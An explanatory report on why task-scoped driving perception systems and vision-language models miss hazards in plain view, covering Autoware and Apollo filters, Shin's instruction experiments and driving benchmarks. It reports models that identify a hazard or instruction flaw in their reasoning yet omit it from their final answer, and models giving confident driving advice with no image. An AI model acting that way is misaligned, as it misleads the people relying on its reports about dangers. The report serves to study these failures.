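# Task-focused vision models in automated driving and the hazards they miss

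## How a driving vision system is given its task

A driving vision system is the software that turns readings from a vehicle's cameras, and often from radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), into a description of the road that the vehicle can act on. Engineers give the system a *task scope*, the set of things it must find and report, such as the vehicle ahead or the objects on a fixed list, rather than having it describe everything in view. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, argues that a system without a scope would have to analyse every input exhaustively, which no deployed system can do without trade-offs. But a system with a scope may leave a pedestrian, a piece of debris or a sign out of its description even when it is in plain view. This report examines how often that happens and at which step.

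Two kinds of product use these systems. An *automated driving system* does the whole driving task within set limits, with no human supervising; Waymo's driverless taxis are an example. A *driver assistance system* steers and brakes while a human must supervise, and it remains driver assistance even if the software does all the steering. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive an entire city trip, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats it as a supervised product because the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Both kinds have an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the makers designed the system for. Waymo's domain in Austin, Texas, began as a bounded area of the city, and the company enlarged it as it collected driving data.

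### One scene through the pipeline

A car might be driving behind another car on a city street that leads to an expressway ramp. A child stands at the kerb, a ladder that fell off a van lies in the lane, and a road crew has put up a temporary "ramp closed" sign next to the ramp.

Driving systems conventionally process a scene through a chain of separate modules, which *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes in a survey of perception software. Sensors collect the data. Detection locates objects and assigns each a class, tracking follows each object from frame to frame, and prediction estimates where it will go. Planning then chooses a path, and control carries it out. Commercial developers publish little about their chains, but Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation that includes the default settings. The documentation shows how engineers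 can build such a chain, though not how any particular robotaxi works.

The default setup in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* uses lidar to detect objects and cameras to recognize traffic lights. Other configurations add cameras and radar for object detection, or use cameras alone. An early filter removes lidar points that belong to the ground, leaving those from obstacles such as the lead car, the child and the signpost. The ladder is lying flat, so it may be too low for the filter to distinguish it from the road.

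Two detectors then run in parallel. A neural network looks for the kinds of object it was trained on and gives each a position, a shape and a class, which works well for the lead car and the child. A clustering step groups neighbouring obstacle points without classifying them. If the ground filter didn't remove the ladder's points, this step can group them into an object with an outline but no learned class. The tracker gives every object an identity and a velocity, and keeps tracking it for a while if one detector loses it.

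The path a driving system predicts for an object depends on the object's class. Autoware's *map based prediction* assumes that pedestrians and bicycles intend to use the crosswalk and computes their paths accordingly. It therefore predicts a path into the road for a child if the detector has labelled the child a pedestrian.

The planner receives the predicted objects, the state of the traffic lights and a map of blind spots. It also receives the obstacle points directly, so the vehicle has a chance of avoiding a ladder that no detector has identified. This is a useful safeguard, given Stratil and colleagues' warning that detection errors carry through into tracking and prediction. They also warn that context is lost between modules. A box labeled "pedestrian", for example, doesn't include the fact that the pedestrian is a child watching a ball roll across the street.

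The system handles the closure sign worst. Autoware's perception design includes a traffic-light reader but no road-sign reader, and in Autoware's *Planning component design* the module that chooses the route works from map data. If nobody has entered the closure in the map, the route still uses the ramp. The vehicle might stop for a barrier across the ramp, as it would for any obstacle, but it has no means of reading the sign.

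### Where the task narrows

The most visible limit is the *label set*, the fixed list of classes a detector learns to assign. *ObjectClassification*, a message format from the widely used open-source robotics framework ROS, has twelve labels: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, and two more for things a car can safely drive over or under. A ladder is an *out-of-label object* because it has no label of its own. It could go under "hazard", a catch-all for any object that can endanger automated driving. But someone has to train a detector on examples before it can assign that label, and dangerous objects have no shape in common. None of the twelve labels can record the content of a road sign.

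A less visible limit lies in the training objective. Developers commonly rank detectors by mean average precision. For each class *k* they compute an average precision AP, which rewards a detector for finding the real objects of that class and penalises false reports, and then they average over all *K* classes:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_K) / K

Ladders do not count towards this score, so a detector loses nothing by ignoring them, but it loses precision on bicycles if it labels a ladder as a bicycle. Training usually also teaches the detector to ignore ladders, because image regions without an annotated object count as background. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) criticises the standard measures for neglecting how severe different misclassifications are. Mistaking a child for a trailer counts the same as mistaking a truck for a bus.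 The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that perception modules may optimise detection metrics that are only weakly related to planning. For example, a detector can raise its score by getting better at detecting distant parked cars without getting better at detecting children by the kerb.

Engineers also write rules about which objects matter in which places. By default, the lane filter in Autoware's *detected_object_validation* deletes unknown objects outside the mapped lanes, such as a ladder on the verge, and keeps pedestrians and vehicles wherever they are. If the classifier labels a child on the pavement "unknown" instead of "pedestrian", the filter removes the child from the object list, and the planner receives the child only as unlabelled obstacle points.

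Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* documents another open-source system, which discards data at an earlier stage. Its map filter removes lidar points outside the mapped road surface and junctions before the neural network runs. The filter is meant to remove buildings and trees, but it also removes the points from the child if the child is outside the mapped area. Autoware applies a similar rule to traffic lights. By default, it searches only the parts of the image where the map places a light, so it can miss a temporary signal at roadworks.

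The optional long-range filter in Autoware's *Radar faraway dynamic objects detection with radar objects* also selects by speed and distance. It keeps vehicles and pedestrians only if they are at least 80 metres away and moving at 5.5 metres per second or more, about 20 kilometres an hour. It therefore removes a standing child or a lead car stopped in a queue, and the vehicle has to detect both by other means. The filter exists because radar picks up many false echoes from static surfaces. According to its documentation, stronger filtering removes real objects, while weaker filtering leaves phantom obstacles that can keep the vehicle from setting off. Any proposal for a driving system to report everything has to address these phantom obstacles.

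Even an object that passes all the earlier steps may not make the car stop. Autoware's stopping module responds only to listed object types within a set sideways distance of the planned path, and it uses a separate distance for unknown objects.

A written instruction, the prompt, narrows the task of a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. The prompt "Track the vehicle ahead and report its distance" leaves the child, the ladder and the sign outside the task, though the same model might name all three if asked for every hazard in the picture. A detector without a label for ladders can never name one, but a prompt changes only what the model reports, not its abilities, so a user can widen the task by rewriting the prompt. Shin measures the *reporting gap*, the difference between the model's answers to the two prompts, by giving it the same input with each.

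### Models that put out a path instead of a list

End-to-end driving models remove much of this chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe networks that take camera images, and in some designs radar, laser or audio data, and output steering angles and acceleration directly. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some methods skip all the intermediate perception steps, while others learn to detect objects or predict future occupancy as side tasks.

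A purer model has no label set or lane filter, so the training objective alone must define the task. Training commonly starts with imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. A ladder affects the output only to the extent that drivers in the recordings braked or swerved for similar objects, and such recordings are scarce. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify rare cases as the weakness of imitation. They describe a further phase of training, on difficult cases from the fleet and from simulation, that directly rewards safety margins. They are optimistic about the result, and say that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to do so.

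Stratil and colleagues note that end-to-end systems lack explicit perception outputs, which makes them harder to explain and validate. If the car drives over the ladder, engineers cannot tell from the path alone whether the network failed to detect the ladder or detected it and gave it too little weight.

### Four ways of losing a hazard

A *missed detection* occurs when the system registers no object where there is one. For example, if the ground filter classifies a ladder lying flat in the lane as road surface, no cluster forms, and every later module treats the lane as empty.

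In a *misclassification*, the system detects an object but gives it the wrong class or keeps changing its class. A child half hidden behind a litter bin might be labelled "unknown" in one frame, "pedestrian" in the next and "bicycle" in the one after. A wrong label can make the system apply the wrong filters to the object and predict the wrong path for it. Changing classifications contributed to a test vehicle's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

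A *reporting omission* is a hazard that the model can identify but leaves out of its output because the task did not ask for it. For example, a vision-language model told to report on the lead car might give the car's distance and speed without mentioning a child in the scene. That answer alone is weak evidence of an omission, since the model may not have been able to detect the child. Shin therefore counts an omission only if the same model reports the hazard when given the same input with an open instruction. The nearest equivalent in a modular pipeline is a filter that deletes an object after a detector has correctly labelled it.

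*Wrong priority* means that the system recognises the hazard or sign but acts on another goal instead. For example, a model accurately describes a "ramp closed" sign but still takes the ramp because it is on the route.

All four failures look the same to a bystander because the car does not react, but they need different repairs. Rewriting a prompt will not help a system whose ground filter has removed the ladder, and a better camera will not help a model that has already read the sign. One failure can also cause another, as when a wrong label for the child triggers a filter meant for roadside clutter.

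### The human comparison

People also miss things in plain view. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews what road-safety researchers call "looked but failed to see" errors. After a collision, for example, a driver may insist on having looked exactly where the motorcyclist was. In the best-known laboratory case, a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, observers counted basketball passes while someone in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and about half did not report the gorilla. Experts make the same kind of error. When Drew and colleagues put an image of a gorilla into chest scans in 2013, 83% of the radiologists, who were searching for lung nodules, failed to report it.

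Most and Astur tested the idea in a driving simulator, as Jarrett (2007) summarises in *How your mindset can cause a traffic accident*. They told 56 people to follow either blue or yellow arrows at each junction, then sent a blue or yellow motorcycle into their path. Of the drivers following arrows of the other colour, 36% hit the motorcycle, compared with 7% of those whose arrows matched it.

A machine may make similar errors for a different reason. Wolfe and colleagues attribute the human errors to limited capacity, since the eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, too short to identify everything in view. Shin, who borrows the human term for machines, attributes the models' omissions to the way an instruction conditions the report, and does not claim that the models share the human limit. The human failures may also be of several kinds. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues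 (2023) distinguish six in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* showed that people who deny having noticed anything can still do better than chance when asked for the missed object's colour or position.

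## Prompt experiments on what a narrow instruction leaves unreported

An experimenter can test whether an instruction causes a model to leave things out of its report by keeping the scene and the model the same and changing only the instruction. Shin did this in June 2026 with 36 driving scenes, described in text rather than shown as images. Each scene paired one of six descriptions of a lead vehicle with one of six hazards, such as a child entering the road. Shin tested four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

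Every model was given every scene under three instructions. The *focused instruction* was to "report the lead vehicle's status", the *strict instruction* was to "report only the lead vehicle; do not mention anything else", and the *open instruction* was to "report all hazards". Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard, and Shin counted a mention only when both said it did.

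Under the open instruction, the models reported the hazard in almost every scene. Under the focused instruction, they reported it in 58% to 97% of the 36 scenes, depending on the model. Under the strict instruction, the rates fell to between 8% and 33%, so even the best model omitted the hazard in about 24 scenes.

### How Shin calculates the gap

Let R be 1 if an answer mentions the hazard and 0 if it doesn't. For one model and one scene, the reporting gap is

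gap = R(open) − R(task)

where the task instruction is either the focused or the strict one. A model's overall gap is the average over the scenes for which R(open) = 1, meaning those where the model reported the hazard when asked openly.

Under this condition, hazards that a model can't recognise don't count as omissions. In the driving set the open rate was close to 100%, so the gap is roughly how far the rate fell below 100% under each of the other instructions. That was 3 to 42 percentage points under the focused instruction and 67 to 92 under the strict one.

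Selecting scenes this way can exaggerate the gap if a model is unreliable. Suppose a model reports a faint object four times in five, at random. If it were run twice with the same open instruction, the second run would miss a fifth of the objects reported in the first, and the calculation would show a 20-point gap even though the instruction hadn't changed. This error is small for the driving scenes because the models almost never failed under the open instruction. It matters more for Shin's image experiment, where they sometimes failed.

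### Nodules, ribs and a yellow star

Most of Shin's experiments concern radiology, where the models left out far more. Each of the 64 written scenarios paired one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a collapsed lung presses on the heart. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, while the open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. Under the open instruction, every model reported the dangerous finding almost every time.

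The image experiment was modeled on the study in which radiologists overlooked a gorilla in a chest scan. Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by pasting either a yellow star or a faint disc over the left or right lung. The pasted object was about 4% of the picture's width. Shin told the model either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the dangerous finding or the star.

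| Model | Finding in text, focused | Finding in text, strict | Star in image, counting ribs | Star in image, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

GPT-4o did no better than OpenAI's smaller model on the narrow tasks. Results varied more by developer than by model size. The results for the disc were similar. Neither OpenAI model mentioned it while counting ribs, whereas Sonnet mentioned it 70% of the time.

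Shin attributes the milder driving result to the salience of the hazards, since a child entering the road stands out more than an abnormality in a radiology report. The radiology task was also more demanding, because writing up a nodule work-up takes more text than reporting the status of one car. The two sets differ in both salience and task demand, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. If salience is the main reason, models would leave out a ladder lying in the lane or a temporary closure sign more often than a child.

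The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, and a detailed work-up can run longer. Three weeks later, Shin reran the focused radiology questions and gave the judges the whole answers. The OpenAI models' report rates were 19% to 20%, about double the first result. The companies may have changed their models between runs, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. The later figures are still the better estimate, and they mean that the models left out about four in five dangerous findings. Shin did not repeat the driving scenes this way. If the models mentioned some hazards only after the cutoff, the true driving rates are higher than the published ones.

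### Checking the star result

GPT-4o gave valid answers to both instructions for 22 pictures with the star. In 21 of them, it reported the star when given the open-ended instruction but not when told to count ribs. In the remaining picture, it missed the star both times.

Shin applied an exact McNemar test, which ignores pictures with the same outcome under both instructions and asks how surprising the split among the others would be if the instruction made no difference. In that case each of the 21 pictures would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that all 21 go the same way, in either direction, is

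p = 2 × (1/2)²¹ = 1/1,048,576 ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

There were no pictures on which GPT-4o mentioned the star only while counting ribs. Random misses would have produced some, so the model's unreliability also doesn't explain the result.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the 21 pictures are independent. Each scene appears twice, with the star on the left and on the right. A later audit by Shin also found that two pairs of the source images were identical, and that two others were a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. Without the duplicates and these two images, eight distinct X-ray scenes remain, and the split is 15 to 0 (p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁵). If each scene counts as a single observation, all eight still go the same way, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. The effect on GPT-4o therefore holds even on this stricter count. The evidence for the Anthropic models is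 weaker. On the same eight scenes, Sonnet's split for the disc is 3 to 0, which chance would produce a quarter of the time.

Another possible flaw is that the open instruction, by prompting models to look for something artificial, might lead them to report objects that aren't there. Shin repeated the test with 11 images that had no star or disc. No model reported one while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, Haiku still made no false reports, but GPT-4o made them on 36% of the images, so some of its correct reports under that instruction may have been lucky guesses. Shin combined the correct and false reports into *d′*, a standard measure of discrimination that is zero for pure guessing. It ranged from 1.38 for GPT-4o to 2.32 for Haiku, so all four models were better than chance at telling images with a pasted object from images without one.

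Failure at the assigned task doesn't explain the omissions either. In the repeated radiology test, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of scenarios but left out the dangerous finding in 80%. It would have scored well on a benchmark that graded only the work-up.

### How little narrowing it takes

In another experiment, Shin used 24 of the radiology scenarios and varied the number of questions about the nodule from zero to three. The models always reported the dangerous finding when the prompt had no questions about the nodule. With one question, they almost never reported it, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189.

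Asking more questions lengthened the answers, to an average of 435 characters with two questions and 1,046 with three, and Haiku's report rate climbed back to 88%. The OpenAI models also wrote more, but their report rate stayed at zero. Shin concludes that output scope, the breadth of what the model commits to reporting, triggers the omission more than the amount of work does. Length alone can't explain the omission, because the OpenAI models wrote long answers that still left out the finding. In a car, the closest equivalent to the single question would be a request for one value, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead.

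Shin also gave the 24 scenarios to three models described as flagships. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, never reported it. But GPT-5 often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, which left 21 usable comparisons for the strict instruction and only 9 for the focused one. These results show that reasoning does not reliably prevent omissions, but there are too few of them to estimate a precise rate.

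Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases despite the narrow instructions, and in one answer called it something "I can't ethically ignore". It still reported 96% of the findings after Shin told it that mentioning any other finding would count as failing the task. Shin suggests that companies differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models, but only the companies can check this. None of the three flagship models took the driving test.

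### Omission or obedience

To the objection that the models only did as they were told, Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla had also been given an instruction, to count basketball passes, and that instructions are how anyone narrows their attention. On this view, following an instruction leads to the omission by narrowing attention, so the objection doesn't offer a competing explanation.

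The reply is reasonable about behaviour, but it overlooks that someone who had noticed the gorilla would have been free to mention it, whereas the strict instruction tells the model to mention nothing else. The experiment then scores the model's silence as an omission. The strict results therefore measure obedience and are best read as an upper limit on what a prompt can suppress. The focused results are better evidence of a problem, because "report the lead vehicle's status" does not forbid mentioning a child. A passenger asked the same question would surely mention the child, and Opus 4.8 shows that a model can also mention something it wasn't asked about, at least in radiology.

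How dangerous an omission is depends on the rest of the system. A model that reports only on the lead car is adequate if a separate detector covers pedestrians, but if no other component examines the whole scene, the child goes unreported. Shin argues that obedience increases the danger here, since a model that follows a badly chosen task more closely also leaves out more. Shin therefore proposes using the gap as a test for admitting such models to safety-critical work. Shin also found that a second model with an open instruction recovered the missing findings.

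Shin generated the scenarios from templates, so 36 driving scenes contain only six different hazards. Allowing for the repeated templates widens the confidence interval for GPT-4o's 8% in radiology from 2–14% to 0–23%. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku, were also test subjects, so each helped grade its own answers. When Shin rescored Haiku's answers with only GPT-4o mini as judge, no rate moved by more than five points. Human experts did not grade the answers, apart from spot checks by Shin.

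A larger gap in the evidence is that the driving scenes were written descriptions rather than images. The text already mentions the child. A camera-based model would first have to detect the child, and could fail to do so under any instruction.

### Flaws that models notice and leave out

In a related study, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models point out a problem with an instruction when an image reveals it. They used 654 pairs of images and instructions. Some instructions mentioned a frying pan that wasn't there, or told the model to put away "the computer" when there were several on the desk. Other pairs involved web pages that contradicted themselves, or tasks that were impossible or dangerous in the scene. GPT-4o pointed out the problem in 35% of cases, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 31%. When asked about the problem directly in a yes-or-no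 question, they scored 65% and 83%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability and suppress it to comply with the user. The yes-or-no scores probably overstate that ability, because the right answer is the same for every question in a category. A model that tends to answer "no" can therefore score well on missing objects without examining the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 96% on missing objects, where the answer is always "no", and 3% on contradictions, where it is always "yes". GPT-4o scored only 29% on contradictions, the largest category, even when asked directly, so many of its failures there may be due to real inability.

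A variant that asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering gives firmer evidence. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 41% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 18%. For o3 the difference was about 15 percentage points. These responses show directly that the model noticed the flaw and then left it out of its answer, so its ability need not be inferred from a second prompt. The four open models showed almost no difference, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the flaw. However, GPT-4o's final answers were right only about half as often with written reasoning as without it.

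The models reported much of the missing information when given a different instruction. Yan and colleagues required them to ask a clarifying question before doing anything else, and GPT-4o's question addressed the flaw in 96% of cases and o3's in 95%. When asking was optional, o3 asked in only 14% of cases. Every case contained a flaw, so the experiment can't show how often a forced question would raise a problem where none existed.

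Shin points out that these flaws are in the instruction itself, whereas a child in the road is a separate fact that the instruction does not mention. The study therefore supports the general claim that models can recognise a problem without reporting it, but it does not measure how often this happens with hazards outside the assigned task.

*MixRea* (2026) points to inability instead. It tested for inattentional blindness under explicit instructions, using 2,246 text-based multiple-choice questions that contained both explicit and implicit information. The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.8% consistency. The study attributes the failures mainly to models' limited ability to combine information from several sources. Shin objects that the study did not first check, for each question, whether the model could report the overlooked information when asked openly. Without that check,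 a wrong answer could reflect either inability or omission.

### Where the narrowing happens inside the model

Shin attributes the effect to reporting rather than perception, based only on the models' answers. Other researchers have examined what an instruction changes before the model answers.

A narrow instruction can change where a model directs its attention. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave two open models 4,887 photographs and asked them to mark the places they would examine, either to find an object, such as a stop sign, or to remember the scene. Zhang compared the marks with the eye movements of people who had viewed the same photographs under similar instructions.

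When the target was in the picture, the search marks of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, had an average correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching and 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Marking only the target could have produced this difference. When the target was absent, the correlations were still 0.45 and 0.19, so the model was also marking places where such an object would usually be. Zhang's maps, built from the attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each part of the input influences the output, showed the same shift more weakly. The study did not test whether a model searching for a stop sign would miss a child elsewhere in the picture.

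The form of a question can also affect how much attention a model gives to the object in question. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 10,000 questions about images in three forms: open-ended, yes-or-no and multiple choice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the area containing the relevant object received 19% of the attention with an open-ended question, about 12% with a yes-or-no question and 13% with multiple choice. Three of the models they tested gave a wrong answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice version of more than 15% of the questions they had answered correctly in open-ended form.

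To test whether attention caused the errors, the researchers raised attention to the relevant area of each picture to the level seen with open-ended questions. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on the 10,000 questions. On a harder set of 300 detailed pictures, it rose by 2.0 points for yes-or-no questions and 2.9 for multiple choice. Misplaced attention therefore causes some of the errors, but the gains look small beside an inconsistency rate above 15% and don't establish the paper's stronger claim that attention is the main cause. For driving, the finding suggests that asking "Is the lane clear, yes or no?" could make a model less accurate about the lane itself. The experiment did not cover hazards outside the question.

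Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, looked for unrequested objects in a model's internal state. Their method translates that state at a given layer into a ranking of all the words in the model's vocabulary. A high rank for "book" means the idea of a book is readily available at that layer. They used 100 photographs with three chosen objects in each and asked one question about each object without naming it. In the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B's language component, the object being asked about tended to rank above the other two, and the order changed with the question. The effect was much weaker when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, so it depended largely on the picture.

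One of their examples is close to Shin's strict instruction. Given a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, the model answered "cup" whether it was asked a direct question or told to ignore the book and name the other object. But "book" ranked much lower internally when the model was told to ignore it. The example uses a single picture of two household objects, and a low rank doesn't prove that the information is gone.

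It suggests that an instruction can narrow the information available to a model before it starts its answer. This narrowing must happen after the vision encoder has processed the image, because these models combine the image with the question only after that step. A hazard suppressed this way might be harder to find in a model's written reasoning than the flaws that GPT-4o wrote down and then dropped. Nobody can yet tell whether the models in Shin's tests suppressed hazards early or noted and then dropped them, because the commercial models returned only their answers.

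### From written scenes to road images

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Shin's driving test, and nobody appears to have repeated it with camera images. Shin ran a small pilot with real chest X-rays and no pasted objects. One model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not calculate a reliable rate because the judges disagreed too often about real findings and the models refused too many requests. A test with road images would also face disagreement among judges, because someone has to decide which objects in a busy street count as hazards.

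The closest experiment on driving scenes is in *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in driving video. It tests how often a vision-language model overlooks an anomaly directly in view, and whether the model fails to detect the people and vehicles involved or detects them but misses their social significance. The model answers four questions about a scene: what the important objects are, what each person or vehicle will do next, what the car should do, and whether anything dangerous or unusual needs immediate attention. *SENSE-VAD* hypothesizes that the failure lies in how the model represents the scene, not in the wording of the prompt, which would place the loss earlier than Shin does. But all four questions are broad, and none restricts the model to the lead vehicle, so the test can't measure the gap Shin measured.

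*Vision and Language* (2026) compared specific and general prompts on driving video using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The system raised an alert when a score passed a threshold. One version used seven phrases for categories of hazard. Another added a general phrase such as "a driving hazard on the road". A third raised an alert only if the general phrase and at least one category phrase both matched.

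All three versions raised an alert in every video that contained a hazard. The version with categories alone matched the timing of the hazards best, with an overlap of 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the others did nearly as well. The version that required agreement raised false alerts in 30% of the hazard-free clips. CLIP doesn't write reports, so it can't omit a hazard in Shin's sense, but the result shows that adding a general request for hazards won't necessarily improve detection in images. Shin's models reported nearly everything when asked openly, but they were reading sentences that already described the hazard. With camera images, they would probably report fewer hazards when asked openly, and more of the omissions would be detection failures that no change of instruction could fix.

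## Benchmarks of vision-language models on driving scenes

Driving benchmarks use camera images, whereas the models in Shin's driving test read a description of each hazard and never had to find one in a picture. Each benchmark item consists of a scene, a question and a reference answer. Perception questions ask what an object is or how it is moving, prediction questions ask what it will do next, and planning questions ask what the car should do. A program marks multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers. For free-text answers, researchers either measure how much the wording overlaps with the reference or have another language model grade the answer.

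Benchmark questions usually specify where the model should look. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark in which a typical question gives the coordinates of an object in one camera's image and offers three answers: going ahead, turning left or turning right. A model can get full marks without detecting a ladder in the lane, because the question is only about the specified object. Broader questions, such as which objects in the scene are important, have a similar limit, since the grader compares the answer with the objects that annotators chose to list.

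### Correct answers without a picture

DriveBench contains 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs, but all of them come from 200 moments in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Xie and colleagues took the views from six cameras at each moment and made 15 degraded versions, with effects such as fog, darkness, motion blur and a failed camera. They also replaced the images with black ones, so that the models had only the text of the question. They tested GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two open models fine-tuned for driving. The table gives seven models' accuracy on the questions about an object's movement.

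| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

"Going ahead" was the correct answer about half the time, and LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer to every question. GPT-4o scored only about nine points higher, with or without a picture. People scored 93% with clear images, on a sample from 15 of the 200 moments. The last three models in the table lost more than 20 points when the picture was blacked out. This drop is a better sign than a steady score, since a model that relies on the picture should fail without it.

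The object's coordinates in the question hint at the answer, because a car near the centre of the front camera's view is probably going ahead. Xie and colleagues tested this by marking the object with a red box in the image instead of giving its coordinates. When they blacked out the image, including the box, Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50%, the score for always answering "going ahead".

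Fine-tuning can make the guessing worse. Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on DriveLM, the question set they drew their material from. After they removed all its visual features, it still answered over 90% of DriveLM's movement questions correctly. "Going ahead" dominates the answers in both DriveLM's training and test portions, so the model had learned to give the most common answer. DriveBench has a more even mix of answers to prevent this.

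Fog, blur and the other effects lowered most models' scores only slightly but lowered people's scores much more. The models may still have detected that the images were poor. When the question mentioned the problem, for example by referring to a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points in snow and 13 in darkness, and some models began to answer that they could not tell how the object was moving. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are aware of the degradation but acknowledge it only when prompted. But the word "snowy" may have made the models cautious regardless of what they detected in the image, and GPT-4o identified the type of degradation only 40% of the time when asked directly.

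DriveBench also leaves out some cases that matter for hazards. Xie and colleagues removed scenes in which another object partly hid the target or only a turn signal indicated its movement, because such scenes could confuse people too.

### Equal scores, opposite errors

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models from 2024 and 2025, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for similar weaknesses. The researchers used 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They compared answers with and without the image, changed the weather in clear scenes, reworded or negated the questions, and asked about the positions of road users at junctions.

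With the image, the models answered 60% to 78% of the weather questions correctly. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%, but they made different errors. PaliGemma was right about two-thirds of the time whether the correct answer was yes or no. SmolVLM was right 86% of the time when the answer was no and 44% of the time when it was yes. If the question is whether the driver needs to slow down, a model like SmolVLM will fail to give more than half of the necessary warnings.

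At junctions, all six models answered 78% to 87% of the perception questions correctly. On questions about hazards, Moondream scored 34%, PaliGemma 38% and Qwen2.5-VL 57%, while InternVL3 reached 81%. Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models are better at recognising what is in a scene than at judging what it means for the driver. The scores are imperfect evidence for this because a program derived the correct answers from image annotations by fixed rules, so a model might detect a pedestrian but disagree with the rule about whether the pedestrian is a hazard. Moondream's 34% is also lower than a coin toss would be expected to score, which suggests a tendency to repeat the same answer more than a lack of knowledge.

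When Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain or snow to a clear scene, the models changed between 13% and 39% of their answers. They treat low figures as a sign that models rely too little on the picture. But rain doesn't change the right answer to every question, and the measure counts any change, whether or not the new answer is correct.

The models gave consistent answers to 79% to 87% of reworded weather questions but did worse on negated ones. When the researchers inserted a "not", five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, and only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than chance, at 73%. A driving system that asks such a model whether the lane is *not* clear may get the answer to the opposite question. When given no image, the models often gave confident driving advice instead of pointing out that the image was missing.

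### Hazards edited into the scene

MovSafeBench tests the problem of unexpected objects more directly, because its question does not mention the hazard. In *Towards Safer Mobile Agents*, Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto (2026) used image-editing models to add objects to 200 images from DriveBench and 200 from a benchmark for guide-dog robots. The result is 7,254 images with 13 kinds of object. Four are ordinary: people, motorcycles, bicycles and cones. The other nine are rocks, debris, roadkill and six kinds of animal, including deer and pigs. The model has to choose the safe direction: left, straight on or right.

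Seven open models averaged 55.6% on the original images, 43.4% with ordinary objects added and 40.4% with unusual ones. Adding ordinary objects lowered the average by about 12 points, and using unusual ones instead lowered it by only three more. The models' poor choices around people and bicycles are the larger finding, although Taniguchi and colleagues describe the drop on unusual objects as notable.

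Even the three-point difference is hard to interpret. The models scored higher with debris (47.1%) and rocks (47.8%) than with people (42.9%), and lowest with cats (34.8%). But the only moving objects in the benchmark are people, animals and two-wheelers, and scenes with a moving object were by far the hardest. Those scenes make up about 30% of the cat images and none of the debris images, so the debris score doesn't show that models are good at avoiding debris.

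In the motion scenes, an object in the centre of the picture faces left or right, and the safe choice is to pass behind it. People got 88% of these right. The models averaged 25%, below the 33% expected from random choice, and LLaVA-NeXT 13B got 2%. Going straight is never correct in these scenes, so a model that nearly always chooses it would score close to zero.

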